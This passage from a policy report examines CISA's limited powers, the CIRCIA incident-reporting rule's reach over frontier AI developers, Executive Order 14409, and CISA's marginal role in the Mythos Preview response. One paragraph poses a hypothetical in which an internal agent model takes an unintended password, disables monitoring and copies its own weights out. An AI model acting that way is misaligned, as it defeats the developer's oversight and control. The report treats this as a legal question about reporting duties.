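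Because of this confidentiality, the public might not learn about a serious break-in at an AI developer, even though CISA would. CIRCIA requires CISA to publish anonymous, aggregated findings from the reports every quarter. But the country has only a few leading AI developers, so it may be hard to describe an incident at one of them without revealing which one it was.

#### Is there a final rule?

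CISA had until March 15, 2024, to propose a rule and published it about three weeks late, on April 4. The proposal would reach far more companies than CFATS ever did. CISA estimated it might cover 316,000 entities and cost them about $1.4 billion by 2033, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. The firm's main complaint was that CISA had not harmonized the proposal with the reports companies already owed other federal agencies.

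Many public comments asked for a narrower, less burdensome rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version, and a shutdown of DHS added to the delay. In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

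The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino. Even if the White House has approved it since then, companies' duty to report could not begin before January 2027, because a rule this costly normally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication. The text was not public when the rule went to review, and Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* concluded that it was unclear how much CISA had changed the 2024 proposal. The analysis of AI developers below therefore relies on the law and that proposal, and the final rule could differ.

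### Would a frontier AI developer have to report?

The law applies only to entities that are in a critical infrastructure sector and meet the definition in CISA's rule. For a developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), the sector would be information technology.

The proposed rule would cover any company in a critical infrastructure sector that is too large to count as a small business under federal standards. For software publishers, the limit was about $47 million in annual receipts when CISA wrote the proposal, and the leading AI developers earn far more. A smaller developer could still be covered for other reasons, such as knowingly providing software or services to the federal government.

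CISA could narrow these criteria, as many commenters wanted. But Congress told it to consider certain factors when deciding whom to cover, and those factors fit frontier developers fairly well. One is the likelihood that foreign governments or other malicious actors will target the company. Another is whether a break-in could expose sensitive information about vulnerabilities, or hacking tools that would help someone disrupt critical infrastructure. A model that is good at finding software flaws could be such a tool. The final rule will probably cover the largest AI developers, though it might leave out some smaller ones.

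It is harder to say which incidents they would have to report. CIRCIA is about damage to computer systems and the information on them. The proposal would require a report if an incident had at least one of these effects on the covered entity:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- a disruption of its ability to do business;
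- unauthorized access to its systems or private information through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider.

The theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would very probably count as a substantial loss of confidentiality. This matters to AI safety advocates because anyone with the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A brief attack on the developer's public website would probably not count.

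CIRCIA puts the duty to report an incident on the victim. Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital must report the break-in if the rule covers it. The developer's own systems are working normally, so it has nothing to report, even if its records show exactly how the criminals used the model. CISA might never learn which model was involved, because the hospital may not know. The duties would be the same if the developer's own model broke into the hospital's network during a test that went wrong.

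The hardest case is a model that causes trouble inside the company that built it. Suppose a developer runs a model as a software agent on its internal network. The model obtains a password nobody meant it to have, switches off a monitoring system and copies its own weights to an outside server. The developer has clearly lost control of confidential information. But the proposal defines a cyber incident as something that jeopardizes a system or its information "without lawful authority," and it is unclear whether a model acts without lawful authority when the developer itself put it on the network.

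One can reasonably argue that it does. An employee who misuses a password to steal files acts without authority, even though the company hired him. The voluntary reporting form that CISA revised in November 2026 asks whether an incident involved an insider threat, so the agency is used to incidents that start inside a company. But a developer could argue that its own software malfunctioned and that nobody attacked it. CISA would have to settle the question, which it could do in the final rule or in guidance.

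CIRCIA plainly does not cover many of the harms that worry AI safety advocates. If a model helps someone design a biological weapon or gives a patient lethal advice, the law does not apply, because no computer system has been compromised. CIRCIA also excludes near misses, since an incident must actually jeopardize a system or its information, not merely threaten to. A developer that finds in testing that its new model can take over a power company's network would have no duty under CIRCIA to tell CISA, although a separate process under Executive Order 14409 deals with the cyber capabilities of new models.

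Even where the rule requires a report, CISA gets only information. It could warn other companies and offer to help, but it could not order the developer to improve its security, delay a release or withdraw the model.

### What "non-regulatory" leaves out

CISA can give orders to civilian agencies but has only weak means of enforcing them. It can demand a few facts from companies, and will be able to demand many more if the CIRCIA rule takes effect. Since CFATS lapsed, it has had no power of its own to order a company to make its products or practices safer.

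The nearest thing to an exception is a set of security requirements that CISA published in January 2025. American companies must meet them for certain kinds of deals that give people or firms linked to China, Russia and a few other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. The Justice Department, not CISA, can punish a company for ignoring them.

| Power | Legal source | Who must comply | What CISA can demand | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
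| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding operational and emergency directives | Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, as amended | Civilian federal agencies | Security measures, such as fixing a flaw within three days | None that CISA can impose | In force |
| CFATS | Chemical security law of 2014 | High-risk chemical facilities | A survey, a security plan and access for inspectors | Daily fines; an order to stop operating | Lapsed in July 2023 |
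| Administrative subpoena | Defense authorization act of January 2021 | Internet providers and others with subscriber records | The identity of the owner of a vulnerable device | Enforcement in court | In force |
| CIRCIA | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Covered entities in critical infrastructure sectors | Reports of incidents within 72 hours and of ransom payments within 24 hours | Subpoena, civil action and contempt of court; no fine for failing to report | Enacted, but companies have no duty to report until the final rule takes effect |

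## What does CISA gain and lose by having no offensive mission?

CISA can order companies to do very little, so they volunteer most of what it learns about their weaknesses. They are probably more willing to do so because CISA has no offensive mission. Without one, however, CISA cannot act against attackers itself and relies on other agencies for much of what it knows about them. In 2026 it also played a smaller part in the government's response to AI hacking tools than former officials expected, though its purely defensive role explains only a little of that.

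### Who does what

Suppose a foreign ransomware gang locks a hospital's patient records. Four federal bodies could become involved:

- CISA can help the hospital restore its systems and warn other hospitals that run the same vulnerable software.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) looks for the gang, gathers evidence for prosecutors, and can ask a judge for a warrant to seize its servers.
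- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, so it may know who the gang's members are and what they plan next. It also helps secure military and classified networks.
- U.S. Cyber Command, which is part of the military, can break into the gang's computers abroad and disrupt them.

A 2016 presidential directive set out much of this arrangement. It put DHS in charge of asset response and the Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, in charge of pursuing the attacker.

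With a warrant, the FBI can act on victims' own computers. In 2021, after hackers planted malicious code on Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world, the FBI obtained a warrant to delete the code from hundreds of machines in the United States without asking the owners first. CISA could urge those owners to remove the code, but it had no power to remove it for them.

### Why a defensive agency is easier to trust

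If the NSA discovers a way into a common router, it can tell the manufacturer, so that every owner gets a patch, or it can stay quiet and use the flaw to read a foreign government's traffic. Officials decide whether to disclose such flaws through a government procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. CISA runs no operations that would benefit from secrecy, so it wants the flaw fixed, as the router's owners do.

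Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and a month later other attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted hospitals in Britain. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organizations had not installed it.

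CISA also does not prosecute anyone, which was the point its chief counsel stressed to lawyers in 2019.

AI has made the question of trust more pressing. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* reported Anthropic's claim that the model had found serious flaws in nearly every operating system during testing. A developer with such a model must decide whom to tell about the flaws, and whoever is told learns of ways into those systems before any patch exists. The NSA could use that information for attack as well as defense, while CISA, with no offensive mission, could use it only for defense.

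The value of this advantage is hard to judge. Much of the evidence comes from CISA's leaders, speaking to audiences whose cooperation they wanted. Companies also work with agencies that have offensive interests. The NSA, for example, has had a center for cooperating with industry since 2020, and it was using Mythos Preview while CISA was still waiting for access.

### How separate is CISA from the other agencies?

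The case for trusting CISA assumes that information given to CISA stays within a defensive agency, which is only partly true.

CISA needs intelligence from other agencies. Its staff can see what an intruder did on a utility's network, but they usually need the NSA or the FBI to tell them who the intruder works for and where else the same group is active. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI jointly warned that Chinese state hackers had gained footholds in American infrastructure.

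CISA also passes information to other agencies. The 2016 directive told whichever agency first learned of a cyber incident to notify the others quickly. Once the CIRCIA rule takes effect, CISA will have 24 hours to make each company's report available to the appropriate federal agencies. Those agencies may use the report only for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems or prosecuting the attackers, and spying on foreign networks is not listed. A company that reports to CISA can therefore expect the FBI to learn of the incident, although the FBI would be investigating the attacker.

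The 2018 Act lets analysts from the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency work at CISA on loan. They could not run an offensive operation from CISA, but an analyst who returns to the NSA after two years will remember which industrial controllers were easy to break into. Rules on protected information restrict what that analyst may pass on, but a company that shares information with CISA has to trust that the rules work.

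CISA also has to keep the information that companies give it secret. In January 2024 intruders broke into the online system through which chemical plants had submitted their CFATS surveys and security plans, though CISA found no evidence that they took the data. According to the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian reported in May 2026 finding sensitive CISA information in a public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. An AI developer deciding whether to describe its defenses to CISA might reasonably worry more about a leak than about misuse by a spy.

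### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It is the main statement of how his administration divides the work on AI and hacking. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives CISA a part in most of the tasks:

| Task | Who leads | CISA's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect civilian federal systems | Homeland Security, through CISA | Issues directives and guidance |
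| Help states, localities and infrastructure operators obtain security tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | Leads |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | Consulted |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities | Office of Management and Budget | Coordinates |
| Develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Shares the work |
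| Decide which models are "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA | Consulted |
| Design a voluntary framework for AI developers | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Shares the work |
| Protect military and other national security systems | Department of War and an interagency committee | None |
| Prosecute people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | None |

(The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

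CISA leads where it already had legal power or an established service. It issued BOD 26-04, its first major directive after the order, eight days later, so its staff had presumably been working on it already. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate." These organizations can rarely afford strong security teams, so this could be one of the order's more useful provisions.

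CISA has less authority in tasks that directly involve AI developers. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. CISA helps design this arrangement, but the Director of the NSA decides which models are covered.

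The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of an intelligence agency for this decision instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The choice makes technical sense because employing people who break into well-defended networks for a living helps an agency judge whether a model could do the same. But the NSA may also want to use the capabilities it is measuring. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects the review period to give agencies time to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses.

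For AI safety advocates, the definition of a covered frontier model is a more serious limitation than the choice of agency, because it is based on cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework. The testing process is classified, so outsiders cannot check where the NSA has set the threshold. Developers can also decline to take part, since the order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

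Three days after the order, Trump issued a related memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI technologies. CISA is not among them, although it is the lead agency for the information technology sector. Protecting model weights from theft is the part of AI safety most like CISA's ordinary work, so this omission may matter more than CISA's secondary role in deciding which models the framework covers.

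### Two months without Mythos

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview publicly because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to more than 40 companies and organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that CISA was not among them, although the NSA was using the model and the Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called CAISI, was reportedly testing it.

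Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities. But the companies and utilities that look to CISA for advice wanted to know which of their systems an AI-assisted attacker would reach first, and experience with the model would have helped CISA's staff answer them.

It is unclear why CISA had to wait. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the administration, which had designated the company a "supply chain risk," and several people declined to comment to Axios on Mythos because of the dispute. The dispute might have made a civilian agency cautious, but it did not stop the NSA, which belongs to the department that made the designation. Axios could not establish whether turmoil at CISA had slowed the agency's efforts to get access.

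*White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that by June 11 officials had discussed having CISA scan federal agencies' networks with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CISA got full access at about that time, roughly two months after Anthropic unveiled the model, but still lacked clear guidance from the White House on how to use it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). About a week before CISA had full access to Mythos, the best-known frontier model, Executive Order 14409 told it to help hospitals and utilities get such models.

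CISA began using the model fairly quickly after that. In July, Security Affairs' *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* described the agency using it to search government software for flaws. This suggests that CISA still had people who could use such a tool, and that the earlier delay came more from a lack of permission than a lack of skill.

### Gold Eagle

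In July, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the order required. If several AI developers and infrastructure companies scan the same widely used program, they may all find the same flaw and report it separately to a few overworked volunteers who maintain the code. Gold Eagle is meant to deal with this by collecting the findings, checking them, deciding which are most urgent and coordinating the patches.

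Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the participants included developers of open-source AI models, though the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, did not name them. The White House said Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and prioritizing vulnerabilities. Its announcement gave no figures for how many flaws the participants had reported or fixed, so it is hard to tell how much the project had achieved.

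Much of this resembles what CISA already did. CISA runs the catalog of exploited flaws and funds the public list of known flaws. When the order was still a draft, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* described the plan to have CISA assist Treasury as a shift from the agency's central role in identifying and warning about flaws. The July announcement quoted Cairncross and the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security, but nobody from CISA.

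The argument about trust also matters most in practice for Gold Eagle, because its participants handle flaws that nobody has patched yet and the order gives the NSA a part in setting it up. The order does not bar the NSA from using a flaw before the patch is ready, and the announcement does not mention this. Treasury is in charge and has no hackers of its own who would benefit, but that does not determine what the other agencies may do with the information. A company worried about this could still report a flaw directly to the software's maker.

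The clearinghouse may also be short of money. The Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funds for it. The White House described the project as using existing authorities and resources, which probably means the people working on it have other jobs.

### The AI task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force." ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

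The White House AI task force is supposed to consult critical infrastructure operators, among other groups, and CISA has spent years building relationships with those operators. Yet CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Little had changed four weeks later, and experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the task force could have trouble working with operators if CISA stayed out.

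Both articles describe what was publicly visible, so CISA's staff may have been contributing privately. Even so, the group's publicly known members include an intelligence chief, a Pentagon official and the head of an agency that sues companies, which could affect how companies respond. A lawyer who had heard CISA's pitch in 2019 might advise a client to be more careful with this group than with CISA.

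The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It asked the President's council of science advisers for a report on AI risks (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability." This scope is much closer to the concerns of AI safety advocates than anything in Executive Order 14409, but CISA has no known part in the report.

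In November, Trump also made Clayton acting National Cyber Director until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Isenstadt and Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. For now, Clayton both oversees the country's intelligence agencies and coordinates its cybersecurity policy.

### Why was CISA's role so small?

The administration does not describe CISA as sidelined. In November the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) presented the administration's work as a coordinated effort across agencies, in which CISA would naturally be one participant among several. The administration has also argued for moving some work out of Washington. Homeland Security Today's *Trump Administration Begins Shifting Cyberattack Response to States* reported that a 2025 executive order described preparedness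 as "most effectively owned and managed" at the state, local and even individual levels.

This account helps explain why CISA offers less to local utilities than it used to, but not why Treasury should run a national clearinghouse for software flaws, or why a task force that plans to consult infrastructure operators would leave out the agency that coordinates with them. Four other explanations are possible.

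#### CISA has no offensive expertise

This fits the decision to let the NSA Director determine which models are covered frontier models. It also fits the administration's wider priorities, since, according to Snow (2026), its March 2026 cyber strategy included offensive capabilities among the means of shaping adversaries' behavior.

If Trump's advisers had wanted only agencies that know how to attack computers, they would have chosen a very different group. Treasury has no offensive mission and still leads the clearinghouse. The Commerce Department has none either, and its testing center had Mythos Preview before CISA did. The Federal Trade Commission and the personnel office also have none, and their heads sit on the task force.

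#### CISA has little legal power

The administration has mostly avoided compulsion in this area; otherwise, a regulator might have had a stronger claim to lead. The framework in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and so is the accord that Trump said AI executives had signed shortly before he announced the task force. The order gave Treasury, which has considerable power over banks, no power over AI developers.

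One important exception came in the summer of 2026, when the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. CISA could not have given such an order, which explains why it would matter little in a confrontation with a developer. But Congress designed CISA for voluntary work, so its lack of power does not explain why it had a secondary role there.

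#### CISA had lost staff and leaders

CISA lost about a third of its workforce to cuts, and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that often criticizes the administration, wrote that the administration had forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials. In a November 2025 memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive, then-acting director Madhu Gottumukkala told staff that about 40 percent of positions in key mission areas were vacant and that the cuts had limited CISA's ability to support the administration's priorities.

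The agency was also short of leaders. The Senate has not confirmed a director during Trump's second term, and his earlier nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026 after waiting more than a year. CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not replaced her by spring 2026.

Several people told Axios how this affected the response to Mythos. One source said Nick Andersen, the acting director, joined early calls between the White House and technology companies but had little influence. Another described CISA as "at the table, not in the game." Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, said the agency lacked the "bench strength" to advise policymakers as it normally would. Companies were also less sure whom to contact at CISA with information about threats.

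Most of these people are former officials or unnamed industry sources, and some probably have reasons to dislike the administration. But the cuts came before the events of 2026, which supports their explanation. It also fits Treasury's role, since Treasury had a confirmed secretary with direct access to the President, while CISA's acting director reported to another department head.

The cuts cannot fully explain this. CISA still had about 2,200 people in June 2026, enough to send someone to a task force. Some experts doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before it lost staff, so its earlier size did not guarantee it influence.

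#### Trump resented CISA over the 2020 election

In November 2020 Krebs publicly defended the security of the presidential election that Trump had lost, and Trump fired him. In April 2025 Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs and a review of CISA's activities over the previous six years. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that Trump associates CISA with Krebs and the 2020 election rather than with dams or telephone networks.

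That person is anonymous, and agencies with no connection to the election also suffered deep cuts in 2025. But Trump's dismissal of Krebs and the April 2025 order are on the public record, and they make the claim believable. The grievance and the loss of staff can both be part of the explanation, because the grievance may have helped cause the loss.

The evidence suggests that CISA's weakness in 2026 came more from a lack of staff and political support than from the lack of an offensive mission. If Congress had given it a team of hackers in 2018, they might have earned the agency a larger say in testing AI models, but they would not have filled its vacancies or improved its standing with the President.

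### Rebuilding

The administration began to reverse some of the cuts during 2026. Its budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would have cut as many as 766 more full-time positions, according to Axios, but by June Mullin wanted the agency to grow again. In September Andersen said his priority was to fill vacancies in the three divisions for cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications. He also wanted more regional advisers and more staff in overworked support offices, such as the security clearance office, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He would not predict when CISA would reach Mullin's staffing target and said filling "critical gaps" mattered more in the short term.

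New recruits may not restore the trust CISA lost when experienced advisers left. A capable analyst can learn the agency's tools in a few months, but a water utility's manager may take much longer to trust a new adviser as much as one who had visited for five years.

On October 26 CISA published a 10-page strategy, *CISA 2030*, with three parts: "defend," "harden" and "prevail." It largely reaffirmed the agency's existing roles, according to *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026). CISA promised to start reviewing its core services within 60 days, make changes over the following 180 days and report on progress after a year. Critics pointed out that the administration had cut many of the activities the strategy depends on.

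*CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarizes one of the strategy's goals as leading national analysis and coordination on securing new technologies, "including superintelligence and quantum computing." The strategy most likely uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, since Trump has been trying to rename AI "super intelligence." The word is therefore probably not a sign that CISA shares the concerns of AI safety advocates, who usually use it for AI far more capable than any human. The goal still gives CISA a stated claim to lead on AI security, which Executive Order 14409 did not.

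The next director will have to decide what to do with that claim. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir. *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) noted that he would inherit an agency that had scaled back its help to infrastructure operators just as the administration was promoting AI tools for cyber defense. At his Senate hearing on November 19, LoSapio avoided questions about CISA's budget, staffing and priorities, according to *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026).

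## Do companies follow advice they are free to ignore?

Some companies follow CISA's advice, though usually more slowly and less completely than it recommends. The best evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity, where CISA has for years published advice that federal agencies must follow but companies may ignore. Other agencies have tried to compel infrastructure operators to improve their security, and their experience shows how much the results depend on the law behind an order.

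### Why a company might listen

CISA can advise the makers of industrial controllers to stop shipping every unit with the same password, but it cannot punish a manufacturer that ignores the advice. The manufacturer may have other reasons to follow it.

CISA's free scans and assessments make its advice easier to follow for organizations that want better security but lack the money or skill to get it. They do little for a company that has decided to accept the risk.

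Publicity can also push companies to act. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) cites an early study which found that software makers were more likely to release patches quickly when the public learned of a flaw at the same time as they did. Large customers have more direct leverage because they can refuse to buy. FedRAMP used this leverage when it tied its certification of cloud services to BOD 26-04.

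Insurers and courts can turn advice into something closer to a standard. An insurer can charge more to cover a company that leaves well-known flaws unpatched. If that company suffers a breach, its customers can cite CISA's warnings in court as evidence of what a careful company would have done. There is little public evidence of how often either happens.

Companies may also accept a voluntary standard because they fear a compulsory one. Regulators sometimes make the threat explicit. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned that it might take legal action against companies that failed to patch a serious flaw in Log4j, software used in a great many products. *To Patch or Not to Patch* notes that there is little data on whether such actions by the commission or CISA changed what organizations did.

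### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA's most ambitious attempt to change companies' behavior by persuasion was a campaign called Secure by Design, which began in April 2023. It urged software makers to build security into their products instead of leaving customers to cope with the flaws. On May 8, 2024, 68 companies signed a pledge to show the public, within a year, measurable progress toward seven goals:

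- more use of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password;
- fewer default passwords;
- fewer flaws of entire types, such as those that a safer programming language would prevent;
- more customers installing security patches;
- a published policy for outsiders who want to report flaws;
- fuller public records of the flaws in their products;
- better evidence for customers who need to investigate a break-in.

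Signers promised progress toward these goals, so a company could keep its promise while still shipping some default passwords. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA had wanted firmer commitments but industry executives resisted them.

By the six-month mark, 248 companies had signed the secure-by-design pledge. Jack Cable, who helped run the campaign, told The Record in *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that "maybe 15 or so" reports showed concrete progress. That is a small share, but no company had reached its deadline yet. Cable's examples included Microsoft, which expanded its use of multifactor authentication, and the network security equipment maker Fortinet, which began requiring customers to receive automatic updates.

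The number of signers had grown to about 300 by April 2025, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025), and the first deadlines passed the next month. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, a web page that linked to signers' reports on their own progress, listed several from the internet company Cloudflare, including one on reducing a whole class of flaws. Microsoft called its first year a success.

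These reports are weak evidence that the pledge made software safer. The companies chose what to report, and nobody compared them with similar companies that had not signed. Microsoft had started a large internal security program in November 2023, months before the pledge, after Chinese spies broke into its email service. It would probably have made some of the same improvements without the pledge. Cable made a fairly modest claim for the pledge, that companies were making incremental improvements faster than before.

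CISA did not plan to remove signers that made no progress. It expected the missing reports to embarrass them. It also hoped to find a civil-society organization to judge the results, because it did not want to judge an effort it had organized. This approach relies on reputation, so it needs customers who read the reports and care about them.

Even so, software companies worried that CISA was trying to regulate them. In March 2025 BSA, a major software trade group, asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity," though it did not mention Secure by Design. Cable had left CISA by then, and the other two senior advisers who led the campaign, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April. CISA's acting director at the time said its approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. One person familiar with the project told Cybersecurity Dive that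 CISA might keep the pledge in name while giving it few resources.

### The catalog of exploited flaws

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog allows a better comparison between advice and orders. CISA's *BOD 22-01* created the catalog in November 2021 to list software flaws that attackers were already using. Each listed flaw must have an official identification number, reliable evidence of exploitation and an available fix. Civilian federal agencies had to fix each flaw by a deadline, typically between one week and six months. CISA advised everyone else to do the same.

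Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, measured the results for Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings. Bitsight scanned the internet-facing systems of more than a million organizations from outside and recorded when flaws appeared and disappeared. The scans could detect only about 20 percent of the flaws in the catalog.

| Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Median time to fix any flaw | 174 days if listed, 621 days if not |
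| Critical flaws | Organizations fixed listed ones 2.6 times faster |
| High-severity flaws | Organizations fixed listed ones 1.8 times faster |
| Medium-severity flaws | Almost no difference |
| Share of listed flaws fixed by CISA's deadline | About 15 percentage points higher at federal agencies than elsewhere |
| Critical listed flaws with a one-week deadline | Agencies fixed 53.6 percent in time; others fixed 34.2 percent |

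The first row overstates the effect of CISA's advice. Nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws in the sample were critical, compared with 30 percent of the others, and organizations fix critical flaws faster anyway. The gap is smaller between flaws of equal severity. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to the attacks themselves, since a flaw that criminals are exploiting also attracts news coverage and warnings from the software's maker.

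The comparison between agencies and other organizations has different problems. Bitsight's headline figure is that agencies were 63 percent more likely to meet the deadlines, which is a gap of 15 percentage points. Federal agencies also tend to be large, and Edwards found that large organizations patch faster. CISA gives agencies monitoring tools that most companies would have to buy. And a 2019 directive already required agencies to fix serious flaws on their internet-facing systems quickly, so they may have been ahead before the catalog existed. That head start would still be an effect of compulsion, but it would come from the 2019 directive.

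The binding deadlines probably helped. But agencies still missed almost half of the one-week deadlines for critical flaws, which is consistent with the inspector general's later finding that most agencies had not adopted CISA's cloud settings. An order without a penalty seems to be a useful but limited improvement on advice.

More recent figures are worse. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual data breach study covered more than 13,000 organizations. They completely fixed only 26 percent of the catalog's flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

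The patching records came from Qualys, which sells tools for finding and fixing such flaws. Writing for the company in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) said defenders were "running harder than ever, and still falling behind." Qualys profits from that message. Its figure of 43 days also cannot be compared with Bitsight's 174, because the two companies collect data in very different ways.

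Still, Verizon's numbers fit Abbasi's description. The median organization had 16 listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11. Multiplying each year's workload by its completion rate gives about four complete fixes per organization in both years. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall percentage, but it suggests that organizations patched about as many flaws as before and had more to patch. If so, many of them were short of time and staff, and firmer advice would not have helped much. BOD 26-04 partly accounts for this problem at agencies by setting longer deadlines for lower-risk flaws.

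Conventional regulation may have a larger effect than CISA's directives. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found that regulated sectors, including health care and telecommunications, fixed critical flaws faster than other sectors did. The paper presumes regulation was the cause, but hospitals and telephone companies also have other reasons to hurry, such as the cost of an outage.

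### How good are CISA's free services?

GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programs for Congress. In 2024 it examined how CISA helps protect operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. It interviewed 13 organizations outside the federal government, and 12 described good experiences with CISA's products and services. Seven also described bad ones. One said CISA's process often took more than a year from the first report of a flaw to its public disclosure. GAO selected these organizations, so they may not be typical.

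Staffing was part of the problem. CISA told GAO that it had four employees and five contractors to hunt for threats and respond to incidents in operational technology, too few to handle major attacks in several places at once. The Coast Guard, the Federal Railroad Administration and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office also said that CISA did not share information effectively with infrastructure operators, according to CyberScoop's *CISA needs better workforce planning to handle operational technology risks, GAO says*. GAO recommended that CISA start measuring how well it served its customers in this area.

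Companies can also stop using a voluntary service. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing system sends participants technical clues to attacks, such as internet addresses that hackers use. Congress required the system in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits over what they share. The act expired in September 2025 and was then revived through temporary extensions. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of clues fell by 93 percent, The Record reported. The DHS inspector general partly blamed CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping companies that contributed data.

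The number of clues shared later recovered, from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. But the DHS inspector general found that a single company accounted for 89 percent. Most of the recovery could be lost if that company stopped sharing.

None of these figures shows whether the system stopped any attacks. In another report, GAO recommended that the White House's cyber office measure the results of the government's threat-sharing programs. The office agreed that such measures were missing but disagreed with the recommendation.

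CISA has since reduced what it offers. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reported in September that the agency was ending several free assessments, including its Cyber Resilience Reviews and Ransomware Readiness Assessments. In August, Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026) released a letter asking GAO to study how the staff cuts had affected CISA's work.

### Two attempts to compel

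#### Pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS best known for screening airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Until 2021 it relied on voluntary guidelines. It had offered to review Colonial Pipeline's cyber defenses, but the company had put this off, citing the pandemic and a planned office move. In May 2021 criminals got into Colonial's network through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The company shut down its pipeline for several days, and gas stations across the Southeast ran out of fuel.

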